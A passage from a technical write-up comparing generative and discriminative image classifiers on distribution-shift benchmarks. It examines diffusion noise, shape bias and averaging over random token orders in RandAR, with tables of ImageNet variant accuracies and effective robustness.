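| Ordinary training | 21% | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| Trained with diffusion noise | 57% | 0.57 | 0.24 |
| Trained and tested with diffusion noise | 78% | 0.43 | 0.18 |

Noise training raised shape bias by 36 points but OOD accuracy by only one. Also adding noise at test time raised shape bias further but made the network much less accurate. So noise can account for much of the generators' shape bias, but that bias doesn't make a classifier accurate on shifted images. Whether the noise-trained network gained effective robustness also depends on its accuracy on ordinary photographs, which the harder task and longer training could have raised or lowered.

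Even for shape bias, denoising isn't the only possible cause. Parti has a shape bias of 92% without any diffusion training. Jaini and colleagues also tested CapPa, which learns to caption images. It is more shape-biased than most discriminative models, though less so than the text-to-image generators.

*DiffAug* (2023) gives some evidence that noise can help a discriminative classifier. The method adds noise to a training image, removes it with a diffusion model, and trains the classifier on the result with the original label. The paper reports that this improved robustness without making the classifier less accurate, even though the denoised image may no longer show the labelled object after heavy noise. However, a generative model produces the new images, so the benefit may come from what that model has learned rather than from the noise itself.

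### Predicting from many contexts

A raster-order model always predicts a token from the rows above it and the tokens to its left in the same row. A model trained in random orders predicts the same token from a different part of the image each time. If it has to predict a token on a bird's wing sometimes from the bird's head and sometimes only from the water, it can't rely on one fixed set of neighbours. Averaging over orders at test time combines evidence from these different contexts.

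Sudakov and colleagues separated the effects of training and averaging by testing RandAR-L with different numbers of orders K. Neither version in the table used the added noise. The last two columns give effective robustness, in points, relative to the ResNet line.

| Token order | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-A | Robustness, R | Robustness, Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
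| Raster | 70.1% | 35.1% | 30.1% | 17.4% | +1.9 | +9.0 |
| Random, K = 1 | 67.0% | 35.1% | 28.9% | 11.0% | +3.9 | +10.0 |
| Random, K = 2 | 72.6% | 40.2% | 34.3% | 12.7% | +5.3 | +11.2 |
| Random, K = 5 | 75.9% | 44.4% | 38.3% | 14.0% | +7.0 | +12.1 |
| Random, K = 10 | 76.8% | 45.9% | 39.2% | 14.4% | +7.8 | +12.1 |
| Random, K = 20 | 76.9% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 14.6% | +8.7 | +13.7 |

Averaging raises effective robustness by 4.8 points on ImageNet-R and 3.7 points on ImageNet-Sketch as K goes from 1 to 20. The rest of each accuracy gain is movement along the line. This split is approximate because of sampling error and because 67.0% is below the accuracy of any ResNet used to fit the line.

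Random-order training had a smaller effect. With a single order at test time, the random-order model is 2.0 points further above the line than the raster model on ImageNet-R and 1.0 further on ImageNet-Sketch, and both differences could be due to chance. Most of the improvement therefore comes from averaging at test time, although this averaging requires a model trained in random orders.

Averaging over something other than contexts seems to help less. In Chen and colleagues' tests, likelihood smoothing, which averages over noisy versions of an image in a fixed order, raised the VAR classifier's sketch accuracy from 36.0% to 40.4% and its ImageNet-100 accuracy by 5.0 points. A line fitted on the logit scale to their seven discriminative models predicts a sketch gain of about 4 points for that ImageNet-100 gain, so smoothing moved VAR along the line. This is weak evidence because there were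 only 1,000 sketches. For DiT, taking two noise samples instead of one at each of 100 noise levels didn't improve ImageNet accuracy (76.1% with two, 76.5% with one).

A comparison with MaskGIT also supports the explanation. MaskGIT learns to predict hidden tokens from the visible ones, so it uses many contexts but no Gaussian noise. In tests by Sudakov and colleagues, MaskGIT-B was 4.9 points less accurate than DiT-B on ImageNet (60.5% and 65.4%) but 3.5 points more accurate on ImageNet-R (31.5% and 28.0%). If the baseline slopes upwards, MaskGIT-B therefore has higher effective robustness on ImageNet-R. On ImageNet-Sketch, its lead of 1.8 points is within sampling error. Sudakov and colleagues used an unofficial copy of MaskGIT because the official one was not available, so its training may differ from the original's.

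How much a token helps classification also depends on how much context the model has when predicting it. Sudakov and colleagues classified 10,000 ImageNet photographs with some tokens left out of the likelihood. Dropping tokens from the end of the sequence, which the model predicts with most of the image visible, hurt accuracy less than dropping them from the start. With MaskGIT's tokenizer, RandAR-L was most accurate when it used only about the first 200 of the 256 tokens. This fits the single-token tests, in which later tokens were less informative about the class.

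The largest effect of token order is the 26-point gain in OOD accuracy on Camelyon17 at size L. Staining differences between hospitals affect the whole slide, so it isn't obvious why processing its parts in a different order should help this much. Ordinary networks also vary widely on this dataset, so the result needs repeating with several training runs. On FMoW, random orders raised both ID and worst-region accuracy, but the worst-region gain could be just what the ID gain would predict.

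Training with many contexts can't explain every advantage of generative classifiers. Raster-order RandAR-L is 9 points above the ResNet line on sketches. On CelebA, the raster-order model did almost as well as the random-order model on the worst group, and far better than an ordinary ViT. Modelling the whole image fits that result better, although a different decision threshold could also account for part of it. On ImageNet-A, the raster-order model beats the random-order model at every K in the table.
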